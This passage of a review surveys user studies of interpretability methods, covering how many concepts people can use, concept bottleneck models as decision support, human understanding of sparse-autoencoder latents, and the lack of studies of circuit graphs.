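| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The third column gives the share of the concepts in the photograph that people noticed. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation gives the model's answer when every concept is marked correctly, so anyone who marked them all correctly would have scored 100%. People's mistakes in recognising the concepts lowered the score by over a third. With 32 concepts instead of 8, people took 29 seconds longer per photograph and were no better at predicting the model's answer. The advantage of concept explanations over example images was small compared with the differences between participants.

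Participants then saw how often explanations of each size agreed with the model and chose how many concepts they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but this is based on preference, since nobody did the task with more than 32 concepts. In the user study for *Clarity* (2026), by contrast, participants used a display of up to 70 concepts to judge whether a model was right. The number of effective concepts, which counts only those used for one class, can also understate the work, because a reader comparing several classes has to check the concepts for all of them.

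Fewer words don't always help, though. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people bar charts of the features behind predicted Airbnb prices and asked which of two models would be more accurate. The charts had between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect. A control group given random importance scores was right 54.8% of the time, and the groups given real explanations were right 50.9% to 61.6% of the time. If people get so little from the charts, it isn't surprising that their length makes no difference.

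### When concepts help people decide

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* is a much larger test of concept models. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) limited the vocabulary to six concepts and analysed the answers of 705 people. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, they judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, with concepts such as "striped chest". The model was right on eight of every ten items each participant saw.

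| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

On the email task, every kind of help improved accuracy, but people who also saw the model's concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only its answer. The concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. On the sparrow task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but neither differed significantly from the group that saw only the answer.

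About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, just significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who did change concepts may have been more motivated, although leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use them. The researchers had chosen sparrow photographs that showed all six concepts and had checked the labels by hand, so most real vocabularies will probably do worse.

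People may also get better at using a vocabulary with practice. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants corrected concepts less often as the study went on, and non-experts eventually recalled more of the concepts. The alien experiments ruled out this kind of learning. But the groups in the 2025 study were small, with 13 non-experts in each according to Bogani and colleagues, and some participants may have lost interest.

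### Few studies of learned features

SAE latents come without definitions, so readers have to infer what each one means from examples or trust someone else's label. Few user studies have examined this, and most of them are small.

The main exception is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which tested 377 participants on latents from six image models. People saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image, and others described it in words. Clicks scored between 71 and 86 on average, where chance is 50, so people had understood something about the latents. But their confidence did not reliably reflect how much they understood. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, yet those latents had the lowest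 click scores and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

Colin and colleagues also ran a control on an older test, in which people see images that activate a neuron strongly and others that don't, then pick which of two new images activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the neuron. People should have been right half of the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one model, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer, and 53.6% for another. The second model had looked less interpretable than the first, but it came out ahead when each was measured against its own baseline.

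Naming a latent is easier than predicting how active it will be. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which most participants recognised that one latent stood for branches and another for water. Their predictions of each latent's activity in new images had an average correlation with the true values of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and people differed widely. The paper reports results for 16 participants and only those two latents, which are probably among the easier ones to name.

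Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students explore a news classifier through an SAE with 6,144 latents. All five knew about SAEs, but they still found latents they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own test sentences. One reason was that the tool showed only a few words around each activation, although the rest of the article also affected the activation.

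Labels can increase trust without changing what people do. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Half of the study's conditions included a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, computed from directions in its activations. People who saw the chart trusted the chatbot more but didn't revise their instructions more often. The chart gave every trait the same prominence, although some directions tracked their traits much better than others. In the study's own checks, the requested level of a trait explained at least 73% of the variance in the score for empathy, but only 34% for hallucination.

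There seem to be no controlled studies of people reading circuit graphs. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* compares groupings by people and by a language model, but scores them with automated measures. A direct test would show people a graph and ask them to predict the model's answers to new prompts, which is one of the tasks *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends for explanations in general. A second group could see the same graph with its labels shuffled. Such studies are expensive, and most of the people who can read these graphs today are the researchers who draw them.
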